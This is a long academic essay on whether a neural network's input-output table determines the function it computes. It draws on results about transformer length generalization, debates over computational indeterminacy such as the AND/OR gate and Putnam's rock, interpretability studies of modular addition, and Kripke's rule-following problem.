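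Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single fixed-precision transformer can do arithmetic for inputs of every length. Their proof covers transformers that use rotary positions and write out intermediate steps before answering. The sums 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on all have different answers, and a fixed-precision transformer can't get all of them right because its rotary angles eventually repeat and small shares of attention round to zero. Qiao and colleagues also point out that many earlier proofs construct a new transformer for each maximum length, so those proofs don't give one network that handles every length.

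Even unlimited precision isn't always enough. Qiao and colleagues show that in their transformer with D layers, changing one token other than the last in an input of length n changes the final output by at most

C · (ln n)^(D−1) / n,

where C depends on the network but not on the input. With two layers, this limit is 500 times smaller for a million tokens than for a thousand. Yet changing one digit can change the answer to a sum, however long the sum is. So no such transformer can do arithmetic at every length and also keep a fixed minimum gap between the scores of its first and second choices. This is compatible with the proof by Pérez and colleagues, whose transformer uses "hard" attention. It gives all the attention to the tokens with the highest score, so their share needn't shrink as the input grows.

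Logarithmic precision gives results between these extremes. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result by Merrill and Sabharwal for transformers that write out intermediate steps. If the number of steps can be polynomial in the input length, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

| Precision | What transformers can compute on inputs of every length |
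|---|---|
| Fixed | Not everything that a Turing machine can, and not even all arithmetic |
| Logarithmic | With a limited number of intermediate steps, exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can, if attention is hard |

The three assumptions also differ in whether they preserve a given network's table. At fixed precision, an engineer can keep the machine's rounding rules, so every row stays the same. Unlimited precision changes the last digits of many rows, so the exact network usually isn't a continuation of a real machine's table. Logarithmic precision can give a continuation if the extra bits are added only for inputs longer than the window. A proof of Turing completeness is about transformers built for the purpose, so it doesn't show what GPT-2 or any other trained network would do with longer inputs.

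### Whether a longer table would settle the rest

A table might still determine the outputs for longer inputs if we knew something about the size of the program behind it. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues study this question in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), for programs and transformers that answer yes or no to a string of any length.

Suppose we know that a function comes from a program of at most a certain size. There are only finitely many such programs, and for any two that compute different functions, there is a shortest string on which they disagree. Let M be the length of the longest of these shortest strings. A table covering all strings of up to M letters then matches only one function that a program within the size limit can compute. Any other function that matches the table needs a larger program.

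For fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues show that M is at most exponential in the transformers' size, and that it is that large in the worst case. For a network with billions of weights, that limit is far longer than any context window. Some pairs of networks may differ on short inputs, but this result doesn't guarantee that an actual table includes long enough inputs to tell two networks apart.

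If the precision inside attention can grow with the logarithm of the length, M still exists, but for transformers with two or more layers no algorithm can calculate an upper limit on M from their size. The proof uses equations whose solutions must be whole numbers, such as x² + y² = z². Yang and colleagues show how to turn any such equation into a program that answers yes to at least one string if the equation has a solution, and no to every string if it doesn't. If we could calculate a limit on M, we could run the program on every string up to that length and find out whether the equation has a solution. But mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can determine this for all such equations.

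### Experiments with longer numbers

Experiments on length usually test transformers on inputs that are longer than those in training but still fit within the context window. The table has a row for each of these inputs, so if the network gets a sum wrong, the table contains that wrong answer. The error is evidence about how closely the table matches addition, but not about what happens past the context window.

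Barman and colleagues trained several small open models on 50,000 additions each and tested them on longer numbers. The table gives the share of completely correct answers for some of them:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
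| Qwen3-0.6B with column positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

The version of Qwen3-0.6B with column positions has an extra position encoding that marks which digits belong to the same column. Barman and colleagues stress that this encoding contains no procedure for adding or carrying. Yet it raised accuracy on the longest numbers from 0% to 34.2%, so how a network represents positions affects how it generalizes from its training examples. Accuracy also doesn't always drop sharply beyond the training length. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on 15-digit numbers couldn't add 20-digit ones, but models trained on 30-digit numbers generalized to 60-digit ones.

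The models may have failed because nobody told them the rule, so Barman and colleagues gave larger models an explicit recursive rule, one that applies repeatedly to its own result. The rule is ordinary column addition from the right, except that the model also removes the last digit of each number after every step.

With this rule in the prompt, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on 5-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers, which was still better than the 26% it scored on 35-digit numbers when it gave only the sum. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0%.

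Most of Qwen's correct 5-digit sums didn't come from the steps it wrote. Barman and colleagues report that only 24 of the 90 came with a correct sequence of steps. An appendix to the same paper conflicts with this figure, reporting that even a more lenient check found no correct sequences. When Qwen added 55,900 and 40,560, for example, it wrote 0 for every digit along the way, and its steps led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

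In the written steps, Qwen removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but it got the carry right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. This makes it hard to apply Warren's proposal here, which would extend the model's addition from simple steps that it already performs reliably. The steps it writes aren't reliable, and the table doesn't show which other steps produce its answers.

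These results are for particular open models, and Barman and colleagues turned off Qwen's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The results don't show what the strongest current systems can do.

### Filter-equivariant functions

Another way to choose a continuation is to assume that the function has a certain symmetry. *Filter Equivariant Functions* develops this idea for functions that turn one list into another. A filter removes every element that fails some test, such as being even. A function f is filter equivariant if, for every filter and every list, it makes no difference whether we apply the filter before or after f:

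f(filter(list)) = filter(f(list)).

Reversing a list has this property. If we remove the 4 from [2, 4, 3] and reverse the rest, we get [3, 2]. If we reverse first, we get [3, 4, 2], and removing the 4 also leaves [3, 2]. A function that repeats the first element once, the second twice, and so on lacks the property, because removing an element changes the positions of those after it.

For some functions, the symmetry determines what happens to longer lists. Suppose we know only that f turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], that it is filter equivariant, and that it treats all values alike, so replacing 2 and 3 with other numbers changes the output in the same way. We can then work out f for [2, 4, 3]:

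1. f turns any list of two different elements around, so it turns [2, 4] into [4, 2] and [4, 3] into [3, 4].
2. Removing the 4 from the output must leave [3, 2], removing the 3 must leave [4, 2], and removing the 2 must leave [3, 4].
3. The output therefore contains each number once, with 3 before 4 and 4 before 2.

The only such list is [3, 4, 2]. The same reasoning works for lists of any length, so a single two-element example determines the whole function. That example rules out a quus-like function that reverses short lists and leaves longer ones unchanged.

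This approach doesn't cover addition, because a filter-equivariant function can't produce a value that isn't in its input. It also excludes the toy network, which turns "b b" into c. Even when a function does qualify, it is hard to know that it has the symmetry. Suppose a table contains every list of up to 1,000 elements and shows each one reversed. A function that stops reversing at 1,001 elements matches this table. It also passes every test of the symmetry that the table allows, since a filter never makes a list longer. To rule it out, we have to assume that the symmetry continues beyond the table. *Filter Equivariant Functions* acknowledges that its symmetries "could be subject to skeptical regress".

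Each of the toy table's two natural continuations follows from an assumption of this kind. Throughout the table, adding an a before or after a single token leaves the output unchanged. If this also holds for longer inputs and for an a in any position, "c a b" must have the same output as "c b". Every row also fits the assumption that only the last two tokens ever matter. Under that assumption, "c a b" must have the same output as "a b", which differs from the output for "c b".

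## What the entries in the table stand for

We have usually read the letters in the toy table as 0, 1 and 2, but premise 4 of the argument for closure requires that we settle what a table's entries stand for. People can disagree about this even if the table has only four rows, they agree on every row, and they have no interest in longer inputs.

### One gate and two logical functions

A logic gate is a small circuit that combines truth values. An AND gate outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true, and an OR gate outputs "true" if at least one of them is. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate that works with low voltages, from 0.2 to 0.7 volts, and high voltages, from 1.0 to 1.5 volts. There are two ways to read its table:

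| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| Low | High | Low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| High | Low | Low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| High | High | High | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The gate computes AND if high voltage means true, and OR if low voltage means true. Two engineers could know every voltage in the table and still disagree about which function the gate computes. Another test couldn't settle the disagreement, because it would only repeat one of the four rows. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave a very similar example in about 1950.

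Fresco and colleagues use three definitions to describe such cases:

- A grounding function is a list that pairs a system's physical inputs with its physical outputs.
- A labelling is what we get by consistently replacing the physical quantities in that list with labels, such as 0 and 1.
- A system is multiply specifiable if its grounding function has at least two labellings that use the same labels but give different outputs for some input.

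The three columns of voltages are a grounding function, and the gate is multiply specifiable because AND and OR give different outputs when one input is 0 and the other is 1. The labels must be applied consistently, because if we could change the output's label from row to row, the same four rows could stand for any of the 16 functions of two truth values.

### Gates that escape

Some gates compute the same function on both readings. An inverter, for example, turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so swapping the labels gives the same two rows in the opposite order. Logicians call a function self-dual if swapping 0 and 1 throughout its table leaves the function unchanged.

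Another example is a gate with three inputs that outputs whichever voltage at least two of them have. If one engineer reads the high voltage as true and another reads it as false, they will disagree about whether a given output is true or false, but they will agree that the gate computes the majority of its inputs.

Most gates aren't self-dual. A function of n truth values has 2ⁿ rows, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. In a self-dual function, each row determines the row with all the values swapped, so we can choose only half the rows freely. With two inputs, 4 of the 16 functions are self-dual, and each of those ignores one input. Fresco and Miłkowski point out in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* that the other 12 have the same problem as AND and OR. With five inputs, only one function in 65,536 is self-dual, so the problem becomes more common as the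 number of inputs grows.

The escape also depends on using the same labels for inputs and outputs. If high voltage means 1 on an inverter's input wire and 0 on its output wire, the inverter returns its input unchanged. Using one set of labels is natural for a language model, since the tokens it receives and predicts come from the same vocabulary.

### Addition that is also multiplication

Suppose a network has four output units and reports the index number of the unit with the highest score. It takes two index numbers as input and has the following table, with one input on the left and the other at the top:

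| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

These 16 entries look like addition modulo 4. Now relabel 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2, 4 and 3:

| | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **4** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The relabelled table is multiplication modulo 5. For example, the original table gives 1 for the inputs 2 and 3, because 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 1 when divided by 4. After relabelling, the same entry gives 2 for the inputs 4 and 3, and 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves 2 when divided by 5. The original table also gives 2 for the inputs 3 and 3, because 3 + 3 = 6, which leaves 2 when divided by 4. After relabelling, that entry gives 4 for the inputs 3 and 3, and 3 × 3 = 9, which leaves 4 when divided by 5.

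The relabelling works because the new labels are powers of 2 modulo 5: 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2³ = 8, which leaves 3. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, and the exponents start again after four steps because 2⁴ = 16, which leaves 1. (The definition of multiple specifiability requires both labellings to use the same labels. We can arrange this by writing 4 instead of 0 in the addition table, since 4 counts as 0 modulo 4.)

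In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir use the same idea to read an ordinary adder as a multiplier. They point out that slide rules depend on this idea. A slide rule physically adds two lengths, but its scales are logarithmic, so the user reads off a product. Larger tables can also be reinterpreted this way. Addition modulo 113, which researchers have trained a small transformer to do, becomes multiplication modulo 227 if we relabel each number x in the table as 4ˣ modulo 227.

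An index number only marks a unit's place in a list. Although we write index 3 with the same numeral as the number three, it might stand for "cat" in a network that classifies photographs. One engineer could build the four-unit network for addition modulo 4. Another could build it for multiplication modulo 5 and assign the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 to the units in that order. They could end up with identical weights, so we would need their notes on what the units stand for to tell which operation each engineer had in mind.

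### Different ways of grouping outputs

A table can also have two readings because we can group the system's physical states in different ways. Fresco and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, in which a system has two inputs and one output, each of which can be a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle for every other combination.

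If we count low as 0 and the middle and high ranges as 1, the system computes OR. If we count only high as 1, it computes AND. Both readings count low as 0 and high as 1, so the function depends on how we classify the middle range.

A similar choice arises for a network that gives the probability that an email is spam. If its table contains 0.7 for a certain email, the network labels that email as spam if we count anything above 0.5 as spam, but not if we set the limit at 0.9. The network's probabilities are the same either way. Papayannopoulos and colleagues treat the grouping of physical states and the interpretation of the groups as separate sources of indeterminacy, though one system can have both.

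### Whether meaning settles the matter

Many philosophers think that what a system computes depends on what its states represent. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* describes a gate connected to sensors and a mechanical arm. The gate outputs a high voltage if at least one input is high. In one arrangement, a high input means that something is pressing on the left or right side of the arm's gripping surface, and a high output means pressure on at least one side. We would then explain the arm's movement by saying the gate computes OR. In another arrangement, low voltages represent pressure, so a low output means pressure on both sides and the same gate computes AND.

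Shagrir infers that something outside the gate determines which function it computes, and he thinks it is what the voltages represent. According to Dewhurst's *Individuation without representation* (2016), Sprevak also holds that we can't tell an AND gate from an OR gate until we know which voltage represents 0 and which represents 1. On this view, premise 4 can be true of a network, but something outside the table makes it true.

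Using representation to decide what a system computes is difficult because philosophers disagree about what makes a physical state represent anything. Dewhurst also warns that this method is circular if what a brain state represents depends partly on what the brain computes. Circularity is less of a problem for an adding machine, because its designers and users can choose what its states represent without first settling what it computes.

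### Whether physical facts settle it

Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, proposes that functional properties, not meanings, determine what a system computes. We find these properties by explaining the system as a mechanism, which means describing its parts and what each does. According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, Piccinini thinks what a system computes can depend on how it interacts with its immediate surroundings. Shagrir objects that we could then treat the system and its surroundings as one larger system and ask the same question about that.

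Dewhurst agrees that nothing physical makes the gate an AND gate rather than an OR gate, but he denies that being one or the other is part of what it computes. On his view, the way the gate transforms voltages is enough to identify its computation. It also distinguishes the gate from its mirror image, which outputs a high voltage if either input is high, because the two gates behave differently when one input is high and the other is low. Premise 4 is then true simply because each entry stands for a physical state.

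The main objection to Dewhurst's view is that it makes computation depend too closely on the material. Engineers can build an AND gate that works with water pressure instead of voltage. Fresco and colleagues argue that, on Dewhurst's view, this gate can't compute the same function as an electrical AND gate because it has no voltages to transform. On his view, two electrical gates would also compute different functions if one worked between 0 and 10 volts and the other between 50 and 100 volts. Copying a network's weights to another kind of chip could also change which function the network computes, even if every number it outputs stays the same.

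Dewhurst recognises this problem and says that his argument, taken to the extreme, might imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent. He suggests that experts could decide which physical differences matter, or that we could accept the conclusion.

Fresco and Miłkowski think a mechanist can avoid the conclusion by counting the kinds of input a gate distinguishes and the units that process them, then comparing the pattern of inputs and outputs. A hydraulic gate and an electrical one can be equivalent by this standard. They report a similar proposal by the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo, in which two devices are equivalent if they distinguish the same number of classes of physical states and respond to them in the same way.

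This is more plausible than saying that water can't compute what electricity computes, but it brings back the problem of labelling. To compare the two gates, we have to match high pressure with either high or low voltage. Suppose the hydraulic gate outputs high pressure only if both inputs are high. If we match high with high, it is equivalent to the electrical gate that outputs high voltage only for two high inputs, but if we match high with low, it is equivalent to the one that outputs low voltage only for two low inputs. Fresco and Miłkowski say that the larger system in which a gate works can settle such questions, but they accept that each gate, considered alone, can be used to compute either AND or OR.

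### Whether there has to be an answer

Fresco and colleagues conclude that there is often no fact about which function a physical system computes. Copeland and Shagrir (2026) define computational indeterminacy the same way in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*. This is a claim of indeterminacy, not just underdetermination, but Fresco and colleagues don't regard it as a problem that needs solving.

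Their main example is a neuron that helps locusts detect objects approaching on a collision course. At one point in the neuron, signals related to the object's size and speed combine. We can describe this junction as adding the signals or, if the signals are the logarithms of two numbers, as multiplying those numbers, because log x + log y = log xy. The neuroscientist Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues found evidence for roughly this arrangement. The neuron compresses the signals before the junction and reverses the compression afterwards, so the neuron as a whole multiplies.

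Fresco and colleagues accept this finding about the neuron but say that the junction still computes both functions, and that its surroundings use only one. In other surroundings, the same junction might be used to add. They speculate that brains could save resources by using one structure for several tasks, but they offer no evidence that brains do so.

Fresco and colleagues also consider whether the surrounding parts have the same problem. If there is no fact about what those parts compute, they can't determine that the junction multiplies. Fresco and colleagues reply that we may then have to accept relative statements, such as "if the surrounding parts compute this, the junction computes that". The philosopher Curtis-Trudel defends relative answers more generally, arguing that a system has exactly one computational identity once we fix a labelling scheme.

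For a network with a complete table, most people seem to need only an answer relative to what the indices stand for. The table for the four-unit network shows that it adds modulo 4 if its indices stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and that it multiplies modulo 5 if they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 3. These statements don't conflict, and someone who uses the network normally knows what its indices stand for. The indeterminacy would matter more if someone claimed that the network multiplies and doesn't add, whatever its indices stand for.

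### Rocks, walls and unlimited relabelling

If a gate can compute both AND and OR, perhaps anything can compute anything. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system open to outside influences implements every finite automaton. John Searle similarly suggested that the wall behind him might implement the word processor WordStar.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) explains how Putnam's argument works for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings keep affecting it. We can call its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and its states in the other three minutes B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, like an automaton that switches back and forth between two states. By grouping the states differently, we can make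 the rock match any other sequence.

Chalmers replies that a physical system must do more than match one sequence of events to implement an automaton. The automaton's instructions also cover states it never enters and inputs it never receives, and the system must be one that would respond correctly in those cases too. Putnam's grouping doesn't ensure this, because the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither group if the weather had been slightly different at 12:03. Putnam accepts that his argument doesn't show that a rock implements automata with inputs and outputs, because a system that implements one must produce the right outputs for its inputs, however its internal states are grouped.

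A complete table meets the input-output part of Chalmers's demand, because it has a row for every input. But its entries can still be relabelled. The AND and OR readings of the gate are both correct for all four pairs of voltages, including any the gate has never received. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement more than one automaton. He thinks computational descriptions would be empty only if every system implemented every automaton.

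Consistent relabelling allows only a few functions. There are 24 ways to read the four index numbers as 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, but they give only 12 different functions, because swapping 1 and 3 leaves addition modulo 4 unchanged. The table excludes all but these 12 of the 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, functions that take two of these numbers and return one. For pairs of tokens in the toy table, the six ways to read a, b and c as 0, 1 and 2 give three functions: x + y, x + y + 1 and x + y + 2, all modulo 3.

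Putnam also argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements a given automaton. Chalmers shows that something close to this follows from a simple definition of implementation. Suppose one machine always outputs 0, and another checks whether its input is a prime number and then outputs 0 in either case. Under the simple definition, the first machine implements the second if it also keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial that stays where someone sets it. To avoid this result, Chalmers requires the separate parts of an automaton's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. This requirement concerns the inside of the machine, so a table of inputs and outputs can't show whether the machine meets it.

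### Whether a tokenizer supplies the labels

A language model's outputs are index numbers too, but they come with labels, because the tokenizer's decoder turns them into text. If token ID 19 corresponds to "4", the user sees "4" on her screen and has no reason to wonder what 19 stands for. A language model may therefore seem to avoid the problem.

The tokenizer determines which text goes with which ID, but not what the text stands for. Suppose a model completes "10 + 10 =" with "100". With the same tokenizer, the equation is true if the numerals are binary (two plus two is four) and false if they are decimal (ten plus ten is a hundred).

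Other rows of a language model's table make some readings much more natural than others. For example, the model may also complete "A triangle has" with "3 sides". Someone who takes "3" to stand for the number four must then reinterpret "triangle" or "sides" too, or say that the model is wrong about triangles. Quine thought that a translator could keep "undetached rabbit-part" as her translation of "gavagai" by adjusting how she translated other words. Similarly, a thorough enough relabelling could fit every row, although nobody would have a practical reason to use it. The people who wrote the training data and the people who read the answers use "3" for the number three, which seems a good reason to read it that way. But we could not learn from the tokenizer how people use numerals.

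A tokenizer's vocabulary file is also a table, and we could read it in more than one way. In section 86 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a builder's assistant with a table of written signs on the left and pictures of building stones on the right. The assistant has learned to move his finger straight across to the picture, but Wittgenstein points out that people could read the table differently, for instance diagonally. Someone could add arrows to show the right way, but we can imagine needing a further rule for reading the arrows.

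A vocabulary file for the toy network might look like this:

| Token ID | Text | Text if we read diagonally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | b |
| 1 | b | c |
| 2 | c | a |

Someone would also have to understand a written instruction to read straight across. The computer doesn't need one, because the decoder's code retrieves the text from the same row and the letter appears on the screen. So there is a fact about which letter a user will see, however people might read a printed copy of the file.

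Wittgenstein also asks whether the assistant's table was incomplete before anyone added the arrows. It seems it wasn't, since the assistant could already use it to fetch the right stones. He had been trained to use the table, and another column or row wouldn't have replaced that training. Most chatbot users have had similar training with numerals, so they can read "4" as the number four without consulting a table of what numerals mean.

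## The intended function and what counts as an error

People who read a network's outputs the same way can still disagree about whether an output is wrong. The intended function is the function we use to judge whether outputs are right, and it may differ from the function the network computes. The difference is easiest to see in networks small enough to check the whole table.

### A network for addition modulo 113

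In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. Each input is two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network could also process sequences such as "= 5 =", but the task doesn't include them. The network scores each of the 113 possible answers, and we can take the highest-scoring answer as its output.

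The researchers trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. It soon learned the training pairs but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

The reported loss implies that the finished network gets every test pair right. If it got a pair wrong, it would give the right answer a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that pair would be at least 0.69. One such pair among about 8,940 would bring the average loss to at least 0.00008, but the network's average was 0.00000024. If we read the numbers in the usual way, its table is therefore the table for addition modulo 113.

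By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network adds. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock:

1. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines these values to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
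3. It scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between the angles for a + b and c. The score is highest when c is the sum modulo 113.

With a frequency of 1, each step around the circle is about 3.19 degrees. To add 60 and 70, the network would add 191.2 and 223.0 degrees to get 414.2, which is a full turn plus 54.2 degrees. This is the position of 17, which equals 130 − 113.

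One frequency gives the right answer only a narrow lead, since 17 would score 1 and 18 would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers next to it score about −2. This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

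### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some seemed to use the procedure Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others seemed to use the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

A clock face shows why this works. The midpoint between two hours lies in the direction of their average or directly opposite it, and doubling that direction's angle from 12 gives the sum either way. In each row below, the two hours add up to 6 on the clock.

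| Hours | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 0.87 | 6 |
| 1 and 5 | 3 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 7 and 11 | 9 | 0.50 | 18, which is 6 |
| 12 and 6 | None | 0 | None |

The method fails for 12 and 6 because their midpoint is the centre of the clock. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get low scores. Networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers far apart on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

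For a single circle, with w = 2πk/59, the two procedures give these scores to a possible answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is the same for every c, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest. On single circles from one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Many networks used neither procedure. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on the test pairs, only about a third arranged the numbers in circles.

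Researchers still disagree about how different these procedures are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats both as versions of one abstract procedure, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, 44 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 2 when divided by 7 and 5 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency favours a group of possible answers, and only the right answer is in every group.

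In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, several of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They found the Pizza pattern in the supposed Clock network too, and concluded that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. If they are right, step 2 of Nanda and colleagues' account needs correcting. But *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a workshop paper from 2026, still describes the procedure for addition as fully worked out. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a different pattern in networks that receive the two numbers side by side, so networks vary somewhat on their account too.

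If we record only the highest-scoring answer, all networks that add perfectly modulo 59 have the same table, so they compute the same function in different ways. If we record all the scores, a Clock and a Pizza have different tables, because the Pizza's scores also depend on a − b. Even then, a program could store a network's scores and look them up, so several procedures can produce the same table, regardless of who is right about the Clock.

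### A network with 69 wrong rows

Another network for addition modulo 113 might give 5 for the 69 pairs of numbers whose ordinary sum is 68, from 0 + 68 to 68 + 0. It would give the sum modulo 113 for the other 12,700 pairs.

| Input | Output | Sum modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 70 | 17 | 17 |
| 70 and 111 | 68 | 68 |
| 34 and 34 | 5 | 68 |
| 0 and 68 | 5 | 68 |

We can say this network computes the function g, where g(a, b) is 5 if a + b = 68 and the sum modulo 113 otherwise. Or we can say it is a modulo-113 adder that makes 69 errors, giving 5 each time. Both descriptions fit all 12,769 rows of the table, but only the second implies that some outputs are wrong.

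The table shows that the network computes g and not addition, so this isn't another case of plus and quus. It is still an open question whether we should judge the network by addition. The same question applies to the wrong answers that language models give to long sums.

We can't choose the standard by counting errors. The network's table can also be described as multiplication modulo 113 with 12,657 errors, since its outputs match the products for only 112 pairs. Addition gives far fewer errors, and g gives none. An engineer who found the network without documentation would probably guess that someone had meant it to add, because addition is simple and fits 99.5% of the rows. That guess about the network's history is sensible, but it would be wrong if someone had meant the network to compute g.

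### Five possible standards

The standard might come from the designers' intention, the training objective, the use people make of the network, a history of selection, or a community's practice of correcting mistakes. We can test each of these on three cases, all with the same 69 unusual rows:

- Mislabelled data: an assistant who prepared the training data wrote 5 for all 69 pairs by mistake, and the network learned this.
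- New use: the developers used correct data, but training never fixed the 69 rows. A programmer now uses the network to produce check numbers. Two offices enter the same pair of codes and compare outputs, so all that matters is that their copies agree.
- Chance: a random number generator happens to produce the same weights, and nobody has trained or used the network.

The table shows whether 5 is an error for 34 and 34.

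| Source of the standard | Mislabelled data | New use | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' intention | Yes | Yes | No standard |
| Training objective | No | Yes, if the pair was in the training data | No standard |
| Present use | Yes, if people use it to add | No | No standard yet |
| History of selection | Depends on which selection counts | Yes, at least at first | No standard |
| Community's practice | Yes, if people treat it as an adder | No, among those who compare check numbers | Yes, if people treat it as an adder |

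The assistant's slip matters because the designers wanted sums, even though training reproduced the labels faithfully. In research, the intention can be harder to state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on half of the pairs for addition modulo 113 and deliberately mislabeled up to 80% of those, or about 5,100 pairs. Large enough networks learned the wrong answers, but the researchers tested them against true sums. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that "generalization" would usually mean success on new data corrupted in the same way, but it also uses the true labels. The same network can therefore have two correctly calculated accuracy figures, one against the corrupted labels and one against the true ones.

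Liu and Lu also filtered their trained networks, keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron. Even networks trained with 80% wrong labels were then almost perfect on the test pairs. The filtered networks have different weights and tables from the originals, so this result doesn't show that the originals were really adding and that something interfered. The originals contained one component that supports addition and another that overrides it for certain pairs. A payroll program with a general rule and some deliberate exceptions has a similar structure. The weights may show that some rows are exceptions to a general procedure, but not that they are errors.

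**Training objective.** Training reduces the mismatch between the network's outputs and the labels in the training data. By this standard, 5 is right for 34 and 34 in the mislabelled case, and 68 would be an error. Oddly, the standard also counts a network's corrections of bad labels as errors. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) reports that networks trained on partly corrupted sums sometimes gave the true answer for corrupted training pairs. With regularization, which includes methods that keep weights small, they often did so for all of them.

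The labels also cover only the training pairs. With 3,830 labels, 113^8,939 functions (about 10^18,352) match all of them, so the labels give no standard for most of the table. To score the other pairs, researchers can use a short program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder. The program covers every row, but it is the standard only because researchers chose it, so this answer again depends on their intention.

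**Use.** Present use is a plausible standard, as the check numbers illustrate. If a technician replaced one office's copy with a perfect adder, the offices would get different outputs for 34 and 34, and the perfect adder would be the one to remove. Under this standard, the same output can be an error for one user and not for another, which seems acceptable. But it is hard to say what someone uses a network for without mentioning what she wants from it, so the standard may depend on users' intentions.

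The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains a thing's purpose by its history of selection. On her account, hearts are for pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Training might count as a kind of selection, since it keeps the changes to the weights that reduce the loss. In the mislabelled case, training favoured weights that gave 5 for 34 and 34. But if a company then chose this network over others because it was good at sums, that choice favoured addition. We would then need a reason to count one process and not the other.

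Burgess rejects this view of hearts, because nobody designed them to pump blood. His objection has less force for trained networks, which do have designers. But then the purpose may come from the designers rather than from the selection.

The selection view also implies that the chance-made network makes no errors until it acquires a history, even though it is identical to a trained one. Similarly, a pebble shaped like a key isn't a defective key if it fails to open a door, so this implication may be less strange than it seems.

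### The sceptical solution

Kripke's response to his sceptic, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, relies centrally on a community's practice. He calls it a sceptical solution because it starts from the sceptic's conclusion that no fact about a speaker makes it true that she means addition. It then explains when other people are entitled to say that she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are entitled to say so if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for simple sums, and if her wrong answers look like slips in a shared procedure. Such statements are useful even if no further fact makes them true. For example, someone who wants five apples needs to know which grocers count the way she does.

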